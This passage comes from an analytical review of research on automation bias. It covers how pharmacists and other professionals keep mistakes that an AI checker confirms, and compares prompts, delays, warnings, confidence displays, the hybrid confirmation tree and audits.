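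The pathologists may also have forgotten their first decisions during the two-week break between rounds. The timer ran during half of the first round too, so some of their original estimates may have been rushed guesses that they felt little need to defend. Sarah, by contrast, sees the green light within minutes of filling the bottle, so the decision she has to defend is much fresher.

The effect of time pressure probably also depends on the task. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people received advice from an AI after giving a first answer. Time pressure sometimes increased their reliance on the AI and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. Extra time evidently doesn't help people who don't know what to look for. In a study of medical record annotation that Swaroop and colleagues also cite, people spent longer on cases where the AI was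 wrong but were still less accurate on them.

### A delay after agreement alone

In all of these experiments, time pressure forced people to be quick whether or not the AI agreed with them. The students in the rotation experiment chose to be quick, using only a third of their available time after false reassurance. To find out whether that choice caused their mistakes, researchers would have to prevent students from answering so quickly.

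Researchers could do this by adding a delay only when the system agrees. Participants would commit to an answer and then see the system's verdict. If it disagreed, they could respond immediately. If it agreed, they would have to wait ten seconds in a random half of those trials, with the original pictures still on the screen. The researchers would then compare how often people kept wrong answers that the system had confirmed, with and without the wait.

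If haste causes the errors, a ten-second delay after the system's approval should help people notice more of their mistakes. If the approval has convinced them, they should give the same answer after the delay. Participants would need to know that the delay is random, or they might take it as a hint that something is wrong.

Two more conditions would make the results easier to interpret. In one, the pictures would disappear during the delay. If people corrected just as many mistakes without being able to look again, time to think would matter more than a second look. In the other, participants would get no verdict from the system and could answer whenever they liked. This would show whether agreement makes people faster than they would be on their own, or whether the difference in speed arises only because disagreement slows them down.

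The experiment would have to be larger than the original. In the rotation study, students kept 76% of the wrong answers that the system confirmed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 61%, researchers would need about 150 such answers in each condition. Each student might produce only about three, so each condition would need at least 50 students, and probably more because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

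If the delay made no difference, we would still need to know what people did while they waited. Eye tracking could show whether they looked at the pictures again or just watched the clock. The researchers should also count the correct answers that people changed after the delay, because a second look can make people doubt a correct decision as well as a wrong one.

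## Confirmation prompts, delays and alerts on disagreement

Designers can try to make people recheck their decisions without knowing exactly why people keep mistakes that a system has confirmed. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

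Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people need such steps because checking every recommendation takes effort. People instead form a general opinion of how good a system is and follow its advice accordingly. After a thousand correct green lights, Sarah rightly believes that her scanner is very accurate, but she still has to read the pills to know whether it is right about the bottle in her hand. A pause will therefore help her only if it comes when the scanner is wrong and gets her to look at the pills.

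### Alerts that appear only on disagreement

A common way to limit interruptions is to alert people only when the system disagrees with them. If a scanner misreads the wrong pills as the right ones, it agrees with the person who chose them and no alert appears. This design therefore can't catch false reassurance, even if people respond carefully to every alert.

In their 2026 experiment, Kim and colleagues tested this kind of alert on 50 licensed American pharmacists, who compared pictures of the prescribed drug and the pills in the bottle. Each pharmacist did 100 checks without AI, 100 with the AI's reading on the screen from the start, and 100 in which the AI appeared only if it disagreed with their decision. A pharmacist who had accepted a bottle might see the message "You selected Accept. The AI disagrees. Confirm or change your response". The AI is normally right 98.5% of the time, but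 the researchers lowered its accuracy to about 79% by choosing more pictures it misread.

After the researchers removed outliers, the checks with alerts divided up like this:

| Pharmacist's first answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,692 (no alert) | 837 (alert) |
| Wrong | 194 (alert) | 51 (no alert) |

The pharmacists' first answers were wrong 245 times, and in 51 of those cases (21%) the AI made the same mistake and no alert appeared. That is close to the rate expected by chance, because the AI was wrong in 19% of all checks. The result might be worse with a system that tended to make the same mistakes as its users. With this AI, pharmacists were still less likely to be wrong when no alert appeared (1.4% of those checks, compared with 5.1% of all checks).

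Of the 1,031 alerts, 837 (81%) came after a correct answer. The AI's lowered accuracy explains much of this, but even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alerts if its users seldom make mistakes. Suppose pharmacists wrongly accept or reject one bottle in 200, and the AI is right 98.5% of the time. In 10,000 checks, it would correctly flag about 49 mistakes and wrongly flag about 149 correct decisions.

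After each check, the pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust in the AI out of 100. Kim and colleagues report that trust fell most, by 18.1 points, when a pharmacist accepted the correct bottle and the AI wrongly challenged the decision. It fell by 16.0 points when the AI's wrong reading had been on the screen from the start, and by 10.8 when the pharmacist had also wrongly rejected the bottle. The researchers suggest that pharmacists blamed the AI less for a mistake they had also made.

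But the paper may have swapped its labels for right and wrong bottles. The AI was meant to misread 16 right bottles and five wrong ones in every 100 checks, yet the published counts for checks with alerts show 90 misread right bottles and 798 misread wrong ones. If the labels are swapped, trust fell most when a pharmacist rejected a wrong bottle and the AI prompted them to accept it, which is the more alarming mistake. Wrong challenges reduced trust most for one kind of bottle, but not for both kinds together, where trust fell by an average of 9.7 points after a wrong challenge and 11.3 after a shared mistake.

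The paper doesn't report whether the alerts made pharmacists more accurate, and trust ratings alone can't show whether the alerts were worth the interruptions. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice With Interpretable Machine Intelligence*, lists shorter task times and higher accuracy among the hoped-for results. Kim and colleagues leave the eye-tracking results to a companion paper.

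Kim and colleagues suggest withholding alerts when the AI is unsure, to reduce false challenges. That would spare pharmacists some interruptions, but it would not help with the 51 shared mistakes. More mistakes could also go unchallenged, because some of the withheld alerts would have been right.

### Asking people to confirm

The simplest way to cover mistakes that the person and the system share is to ask for confirmation when the two agree as well. Several of the experiments described earlier came close to this by requiring everyone to give a final answer after seeing the system's verdict. Even so, the students in the rotation experiment kept about three quarters of the wrong answers the system had confirmed, and the Swedish physicians kept all of theirs.

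None of these researchers set out to test confirmation prompts. Everyone in their experiments had the chance to reconsider, so we can't tell how many more mistakes would have survived without that chance. But the results give little reason to expect just an "Are you sure?" message to help much. Someone who has just seen a system agree with them is already sure, and the message gives them no new evidence.

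A prompt that asks people to restate their decision could do more if they had to look at something to answer it. For example, Sarah could be asked to type the imprint she sees on the pills, and software could compare her answer with the prescription. The prompt would then give the bottle a small second check as well as make her pause, though she could still answer correctly out of habit by typing the imprint she expects to see.

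### Making people wait

Buçinca and colleagues tested delays in an early experiment on cognitive forcing with AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some people had no AI. Others immediately saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, sometimes with a note about the AI's confidence. The rest used one of three forcing designs: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

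The simulated AI picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. People identified the right one this often:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of people who chose the wrong ingredient the AI suggested from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did much better on these questions, so forcing prevented less than half of the harm from the AI's mistakes. It also didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging by the published averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If that difference is real, forcing also made some people reject correct advice.

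The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether a wait works better than having people answer first. The wait also came before the suggestion, so people could use the time to find their own answer. Sarah's wait would come after she had filled the bottle and seen the green light, and she might spend it thinking about the next prescription.

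Some people in the group that answered first must have independently chosen the same wrong ingredient as the AI. These would be cases of false reassurance, but Buçinca and colleagues don't separate them from cases in which people switched to the AI's answer.

### Asking for reasons

People can think about something else during a delay, but a question at least directs their attention. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recommends "reflection machines", which ask people questions about a system's recommendation before they act on it. A reflection machine might ask a doctor why the system made its diagnosis, whether another diagnosis would fit, or what the system may have overlooked about the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people are less likely to defer blindly to such a tool because it asks questions instead of supplying answers.

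Jovchevski and colleagues also recommend "defeaters", signals that give people a reason to doubt the system. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind a recommendation, such as a blurred photograph. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as laboratory results that fit another disease better. They prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because these show the user the contrary evidence.

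That preference is hard to act on in cases of false reassurance. When Sarah's scanner misreads Z as X, its reading contains no evidence against X, so a rebutting defeater would have to draw on something else, such as the weight of the pills or a list of drugs that staff have confused before. But the system can ask a reflection question, such as "What else could these pills be?", without detecting any error.

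Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical argument and don't test either tool. They accept that reflection needs time, that too many defeaters could overload people, and that answering questions could become routine. They reply to the last objection that a well-designed system would vary its follow-up questions and respond to what people write. That might work for a doctor with a difficult diagnosis, but a pharmacist with hundreds of bottles to check is unlikely to want to answer questions about each one.

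If staff have to justify every decision to override a system but can accept its advice with one click, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that people may then stop challenging the system even when they have good reasons to. To reduce false reassurance, it would make more sense to ask for a reason in some of the cases where the person and the system agree. Organizations could also hold people accountable for results without requiring a written reason each time. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Linda Skitka and others in which people made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer only for how well they tracked a target.

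The evidence for forcing people to think is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar difference in the harder part of their task, choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the success rate from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others. The two groups improved by similar amounts at identifying just the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Forcing may help most people look again, but not help all of them solve a harder problem.

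### Making a second look easier

If people don't check an AI's answer because checking takes too much effort, making it easier may be better than demanding more thought. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, participants interpreted chest X-rays with an AI's help, and some received explanations that they could check against the image. When the AI was wrong, participants looked back and forth between its output and the X-ray more often, and the increase was larger for those with checkable explanations. They also spent longer looking at the X-ray and seemed less likely to accept wrong advice without checking it. They rejected more of the wrong advice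 too, but the researchers treat that result as background, not as a firm finding.

This suggests that a pharmacy prompt should show Sarah the evidence she needs, such as an enlarged photograph of the imprint on her pills beside a reference picture of drug X. She could compare the two in a couple of seconds without reopening the bottle.

### Warning people that the system makes mistakes

All of these methods interrupt people during the work. A warning at the start takes almost no effort, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether it helps. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples for a fictitious disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI's recommendation appeared with each of the first 60 samples. It was correct for 50 samples but wrong every time for one kind of sample, which appeared ten times.

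In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest learned nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third experiments, some participants read a general message that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong:

| | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
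|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 29% | – |
| Experiment 2: general message | 17% | 30% | – |
| Experiment 3: general message | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The warnings roughly halved the errors in the first two experiments. The third experiment, with 243 participants, repeated the second and added a group that worked without AI. This time, the same warning made almost no difference. People with AI made about eight times as many of these errors as people without it, whether or not they had read the warning.

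The warning may have had a delayed benefit. When the AI was switched off in the third experiment, people who had read the warning misclassified 15% of these samples, compared with 24% for those who had used the AI without the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI. The warned group was not significantly worse than the group that had never had the AI, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups wasn't significant either.

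The wording may also matter. Students told that the AI was 20% wrong made errors on 13% of the samples it got wrong, compared with 20% for those told that it was 80% correct and 29% for those told nothing. However, the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

The participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy help explain why a warning can fail. People can know that a system is sometimes wrong and still not recognize when it is. In the first experiment, students who had received no information guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. Their guess was closer to the true figure of 17% than that of either informed group, yet they followed the AI's mistakes most often. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had used the AI said they had noticed it making errors.

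These participants saw the recommendation before choosing an answer, so the experiments don't show how a warning affects someone whose answer the system has confirmed. A warning would probably help that person less, because they would have to doubt both the system and themselves. An accurate warning about Sarah's scanner, such as "This system is wrong 1.5% of the time", could even increase trust in it, because the error rate sounds so low.

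### What interruptions cost

The usual objections to prompts and delays are that people dislike them, lose time to them and learn to click through them. Buçinca and colleagues report that people did better on the questions the AI got wrong when they used forcing designs, which they liked and trusted less. But the dislike was mild. People rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that was not significant. They rated the forcing designs significantly more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64.

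Those ratings came from people who did a 15-minute task once. The burden grows when the interruptions continue all day. A pharmacist who checks 300 bottles and waits 30 seconds for each would lose two and a half hours. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse.

Prompt fatigue is harder to measure than lost time, because a high dismissal rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. In the 2026 pharmacist experiment, 81% of the alerts were wrong, so a perfectly careful person would have looked almost the same as someone who dismissed every alert. To tell them apart, researchers have to check which alerts people dismiss.

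In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, two junior pharmacists reviewed prescriptions with AI alerts, each linked to evidence from the drug's package insert. The researchers recorded whether the pharmacists accepted or overrode each alert, then compared the overridden alerts with a reference standard to see which had been correct. If people often override correct alerts, they may have stopped reading them. Attaching evidence to each alert should make that less likely, because it is much easier to ignore a message that appears hundreds of times a day, gives no reason and is almost always unnecessary.

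### Choosing which agreements to interrupt

One reply to these objections is to prompt people after only some agreements. In the pharmacist experiment, the pharmacists and the AI agreed 3,743 times, and 51 of those agreements were mistakes. Prompting after every agreement would have interrupted the pharmacists about 73 times for each shared mistake, while the alerts on disagreement interrupted them about five times for each mistake the alerts flagged.

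In an ordinary pharmacy the ratio would be worse. Suppose again that pharmacists wrongly accept or reject one bottle in 200 and that the AI is right 98.5% of the time. If the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs, both will be wrong in about one of every 13,000 agreements, and pharmacists would stop reading a prompt that was so rarely useful. If the AI repeats 30% of the pharmacists' mistakes, the figure rises to about one in 650. Prompts after agreement are therefore most useful where a system tends to make the same mistakes as its users.

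The prompts will reach more mistakes if a pharmacy can predict where the mistakes will happen. In the pharmacist experiment, 93% of the AI's wrong readings confused drugs of the same colour and shape, which people might also be expected to confuse. Colour and shape alone wouldn't narrow down the prompts enough, because about half of the bottles contained white pills and 60% contained round ones. But a pharmacy could list the pairs of drugs that its scanner had confused in testing. If the listed drugs accounted for a tenth of the agreements and half of the shared mistakes, prompting only for those drugs would reach one mistake in about 15 interruptions instead of one in 73.

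A pharmacy could also reserve prompts for drugs that would be especially dangerous if they reached the wrong person. This wouldn't make shared mistakes any easier to find, but each one that a pharmacist caught would matter more. With any such list, however, staff may come to treat the absence of a prompt as a further sign that a bottle is safe.

Random prompts avoid that problem because pharmacists can't infer anything from not getting one. But they are a poor way to catch mistakes. Prompts after a random tenth of the agreements in the experiment would have reached only about five of the 51 shared mistakes. They might keep pharmacists more alert in general, but this has not been shown.

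Random prompts would be more useful as a test. Kim and colleagues gave no prompt after agreement, and neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Vicente and Matute compared agreements that led to a prompt with agreements that didn't. A pharmacy could make that comparison by prompting staff after randomly chosen agreements. Someone else would have to inspect a sample of bottles from both groups before they left the building. Because shared mistakes are rare, the sample would have to be very large or include some deliberately misfilled bottles.

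## Keeping the second check independent and showing its doubts

Prompts and delays are meant to change how people respond to a system's approval. Designers can instead change what information the system uses, when it gives its verdict and how it expresses it.

One change is to hide the person's answer from the system. Someone checking an answer with a chatbot can ask the original question without revealing the answer, so the chatbot can't simply agree with it. A pill scanner has a less obvious version of this problem, because it could use the prescription as a clue. Suppose the photo of Sarah's pills fits drug Z ten times as well as drug X. A scanner that uses only the photo will identify the pills as Z and raise a flag. But if the scanner also takes into account that 99 of every 100 bottles labelled X contain X, and the other contains Z, the odds become about ten to one in favour of X and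 the light turns green.

The second scanner would make fewer mistakes overall, because most bottles are right. But it relies on the assumption that Sarah probably filled the bottle correctly, which is what it is supposed to check. The AI in the pharmacist experiments avoided this by identifying the pills from the photo before comparing the result with the prescription.

### Advice before or after the decision

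People who see a system's advice before they have an answer may anchor on it. If they answer first, they have their own view to set against bad advice, but they may also have made a mistake that the system can confirm.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the AI's results and could revise their answers.

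The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. At that threshold, the chance that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points among those who saw the AI first, but by only 11 among those who answered first. Answering first therefore reduced anchoring. But the radiologists who did so changed their answers on only about 5% of the findings where the AI disagreed with them, even though it was more accurate than they were. The two groups were about equally accurate and took about the same time.

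Yin, Ngiam and Tan, in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found a clear advantage in giving AI advice after a person has made their own judgment. Physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud, either without AI, with AI advice from the start, or with AI advice after an initial diagnosis. The third group was the most accurate, and the group without AI was the least accurate. Physicians in the third group also examined the clinical information more thoroughly, were better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

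The difference may come from how people had to use the advice. Yin's physicians engaged with the AI's reasons, and having to think aloud may have encouraged this. Fogliato's radiologists got only a flag and a confidence score for each finding, and taking these seriously meant reopening an X-ray they had just finished. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, suggests another reason: late advice makes a contradiction more obvious, which can threaten the professional identity of senior experts in particular.

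Neither order solves the problem of shared mistakes. In Fogliato's experiment, the radiologists who answered first were wrong on 10% of findings and the AI on 6%, but the two disagreed on only 11%. Both must therefore have been wrong on roughly 2.5% of findings, or about 260. The radiologists changed only five answers that the AI had agreed with.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

One way out of the dilemma is never to show people the advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final. This is close to Kempt and Nagel's rule for medical second opinions, except that here the first person never learns what the AI concluded.

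Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, using more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions from ten existing datasets on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos and misleading headlines. They simulated the tree by combining people's unaided answers with the AI's and using another person's unaided answer to break each tie, so nobody in the study worked under the tree's rules.

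The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The averages they report let us estimate what happens in 100 typical cases, if we assume that people never change an answer the AI agrees with:

| First person and AI | Cases | Wrong final answers with AI advice | Wrong final answers with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 21 | 14 | 6 |
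| Person right, AI wrong | 13 | 3 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 23 |

The tree does better because people cling to their first answers. When the AI correctly contradicted them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while the second person in the tree, with no earlier answer to defend, gave the correct answer 71% of the time. Clinging to a first answer helps, however, when that answer is right and the AI is wrong. People kept their answer in 80% of these cases, while the second person sided with the first in only 47%.

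The tree does not catch the ten cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. It prevents the AI's agreement from making anyone more confident, but then accepts the shared answer automatically. If Sarah and the scanner both concluded that her bottle held X, the bottle would leave the pharmacy without another check. These ten cases make up more than 40% of the tree's remaining errors.

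The comparison also favours the tree because the tree uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while AI advice needs only one person. People might behave differently under the real procedure. The first person might be less careful, knowing that someone else will settle any disagreement, and the second might be more careful, knowing that every case they see is in dispute.

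### Showing pharmacists the AI's uncertainty

If people are going to see a system's advice, the system can at least show how confident it is. Lester, Rowell and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), with the 30 pharmacists whose trust ratings Kim and colleagues reported in 2025. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI. Fifteen got plain advice, which was just the four checkboxes described earlier. The other 15 also saw a histogram of 50 predictions by the AI. A single green bar meant the predictions were consistently confident, while a spread of colours meant they varied.

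The pharmacists made the right decision this often:

| AI's recommendation | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly rejects a wrong bottle | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly approves a wrong bottle | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Rightly approves a right bottle | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly rejects a right bottle | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(The figures without AI come from a different set of bottles and are averages for all the wrong bottles and all the right ones.)

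There is very little evidence for Lester and colleagues' conclusion that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists against wrong approvals. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals, so 76.7% is 23 correct decisions out of 30, and 83.3% is 25 out of 30. If two decisions had gone the other way, there would have been no difference. At the rate for pharmacists without AI, about 24 of the 30 decisions would have been correct, so we can't tell from this trial whether wrong approvals did any harm.

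The histogram also gave no warning in these cases. Kim and colleagues report that it showed high certainty when the AI approved the wrong drug, much as it did for correct approvals. The spread of colours appeared mainly when the AI rejected a bottle, which the checkboxes had already shown. If the histogram helped with wrong approvals, it may have done so as a general reminder that the AI could make mistakes.

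The figures for false alarms are more reliable, because each pharmacist saw 16 of them. With plain advice, false alarms reduced correct decisions by about 13 percentage points compared with working alone, while wrong approvals reduced them by less than five. That fits the view that false alarms change decisions at least as much as wrong approvals do.

#### Were wrong approvals faster?

Lester and colleagues list average response times for the four kinds of recommendation without labelling them. The times could follow the order in which the text discusses the cases or the order of the rows in the results chart. The researchers also say that responses were never faster with plain advice than with no AI, and that they were faster with advice that showed uncertainty in every case except false alarms. If wrong bottles had one average time without AI and right bottles had another, only the chart's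 order fits both statements.

On that reading, pharmacists took longer when the AI approved a wrong bottle than when it approved a right one. They took 7.72 seconds versus 5.08 with plain advice, and 5.80 versus 4.82 with uncertainty shown. With plain advice, they also took longer over wrong approvals than over correct warnings, which took them 6.33 seconds.

This is the opposite of the result in the mental rotation experiment, in which students decided faster after false reassurance than after an accidental warning. But most of these pharmacists noticed the wrong drug, and the green boxes contradicted what they could see. The averages don't show how quickly the few who accepted the wrong bottle decided. The pharmacists also hadn't filled the bottles, so the AI wasn't confirming a choice of their own.

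#### What the pharmacists looked at and how much they trusted the AI

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the same pharmacists' eyes through their webcams. In more than 40% of the checks with AI, pharmacists looked at its output before looking at either picture of the pills. Showing advice beside the evidence can therefore be equivalent to showing the advice first.

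Pharmacists spent a median of 0.92 seconds looking at the pills in the bottle when they had the histogram, compared with 0.80 seconds with plain advice or no AI. They looked longer when the AI's advice was wrong (1.30 seconds) than when it was right (0.81). But eight out of nine pieces of wrong advice were false alarms, so the 1.30-second figure mostly reflects how people respond to a warning and is little evidence that they would catch a wrong approval.

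The histogram also changed where pharmacists looked last. Without AI, their final look before deciding was at the pills in the bottle in 66% of checks. This fell to 48% with plain advice and 24% with the histogram. In about half of the checks with the histogram, it was the last thing they looked at. They may have used it to decide whether they had looked enough. One pharmacist told Kim and colleagues, "As soon as the uncertainty plot became red and yellow, I slowed down." Another found it easier to decide when the bar was all green. If the AI were wrong but showed high confidence, the histogram would give the pharmacist no reason to slow down.

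Pharmacists who had the histogram trusted the AI more by the end of the experiment. But they lost more trust than those without it when the AI approved a wrong drug, perhaps because it had displayed high certainty. They even lost trust when the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, probably because the histogram made it look uncertain.

### Other tests of confidence displays

A confidence display helps people only if the system's confidence is usually lower when it is wrong. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a simulated AI whose advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right half the time. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with fitting labels (high for right answers, low for wrong ones), but by only two points when the labels were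 reversed. Wrong advice labelled high confidence did the most harm.

Everyone saw the same label on the same puzzle, so some of this gap may come from differences between the puzzles. The experiment is good evidence that misleading labels are worse than accurate ones, but it can't show whether accurate labels are better than none, because nobody saw the advice without a label.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, did make that comparison and found no net benefit. In their experiment, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant the advice had a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate.

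| | No confidence shown | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| Time for correct decisions | 11.3 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

The students used the labels sensibly, relying more on advice that was more likely to be right. But this made them less likely to catch mistakes labelled with high confidence. The "somewhat confident" label didn't make up for this, because students rejected wrong advice with that label about as often as students who saw no labels did. Showing how the system had worked out its recommendation was more useful. It raised the share of correct advice that students accepted from about 86% to 91% and sped up correct decisions, though it didn't help them reject wrong advice either.

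Confidence displays can still be better than no AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. Seeing the AI's estimated probability made them significantly more accurate, and a signal with three levels worked about as well as the exact probability. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm to their accuracy.

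The most accurate design let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases. Showing people the AI's estimate in those cases made almost no difference to accuracy, so keeping their judgment independent would have sacrificed very little. But nobody would check the AI's confident answers under this design. That may be acceptable for judging statements, where every mistake counts the same, but it would be dangerous in a pharmacy whose scanner makes confident mistakes.

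The source of the uncertainty may also matter. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. People relied on the AI less when it displayed uncertainty, and the drop was larger when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Sarah would need to pay attention to both, because a blurred photo and a drug that was rare in the scanner's training data are equally good reasons to read the imprint herself.

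### Naming the drug and raising the bar for approval

A scanner could also report which drug it detects without approving anything. Sarah would see the drug's name and its usual colour, shape and imprint instead of a green light, and would have to compare these with the prescription and the pills. If the scanner misread Z as X, it would display the wrong name, but it would also display X's imprint, which she could check against the pills in the bottle. However, she might read "X", see that it matched the prescription and treat the match as approval.

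None of the pharmacist experiments compared naming a drug with approving it, and the system in the rotation experiment always did both at once.

The system could also require stronger evidence for an approval than for a flag. The scanner would turn green only when it estimated a very high probability that the pills were X, and would otherwise prompt a manual check. Kim and colleagues support systems that favour flagging in pharmacies, where a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed error. The pharmacists in their study also lost more trust after a wrong approval than after a false alarm.

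A stricter threshold helps more if wrong approvals are less certain than right ones. Suppose a scanner approves 10,000 bottles, five of them wrongly, and a stricter threshold sends the least certain 5% back for a manual check. If three of the five wrong approvals are among those 500 bottles, staff do about 170 extra checks for each one. If wrong approvals look just as certain as right ones, staff do an average of 2,000 extra checks for each one. The two wrong approvals in the pharmacist trial were closer to the second case, because their histograms showed high confidence.

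The fact-checking experiment tested a similar threshold, above which the AI decided alone, but its participants had not already chosen an answer. The pharmacist trial used a single threshold throughout, so it doesn't show what effect a stricter one would have.

### Auditing cases where everyone agrees

Alerts that appear only on disagreement and the hybrid confirmation tree both miss cases where the person and the system make the same mistake. An organization could catch some of these by having a second person review a random sample of the cases where the two agree. Neither Berger and colleagues nor the pharmacist trial tested this.

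Berger's results suggest that a second opinion is not enough for an audit. In the 100 typical cases, the person and the AI agreed 66 times, and both were wrong in ten of these. When the AI was right, the person was wrong in 21 of 77 cases, or 27%. If a second person could overrule the agreed answers and was wrong at about the same rate on the 56 correct ones, they would introduce about 15 new mistakes, more than the ten they could correct.

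An auditor therefore needs better evidence than the person and the automated system had, such as a biopsy for a skin lesion. Such evidence is easier to get in a pharmacy, where someone can tip out the pills and compare each imprint with a reference.

Audits can also show how often the system repeats its users' mistakes, which can't be learned from disagreements alone. But the samples must be large. If a pharmacy audited 1,000 agreements and found no mistakes, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000, about twice the rate in the earlier example of a scanner that repeats 30% of pharmacists' errors.

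The auditor should also identify the pills before learning what Sarah and the scanner decided. Otherwise, two matching approvals could reassure the auditor too.
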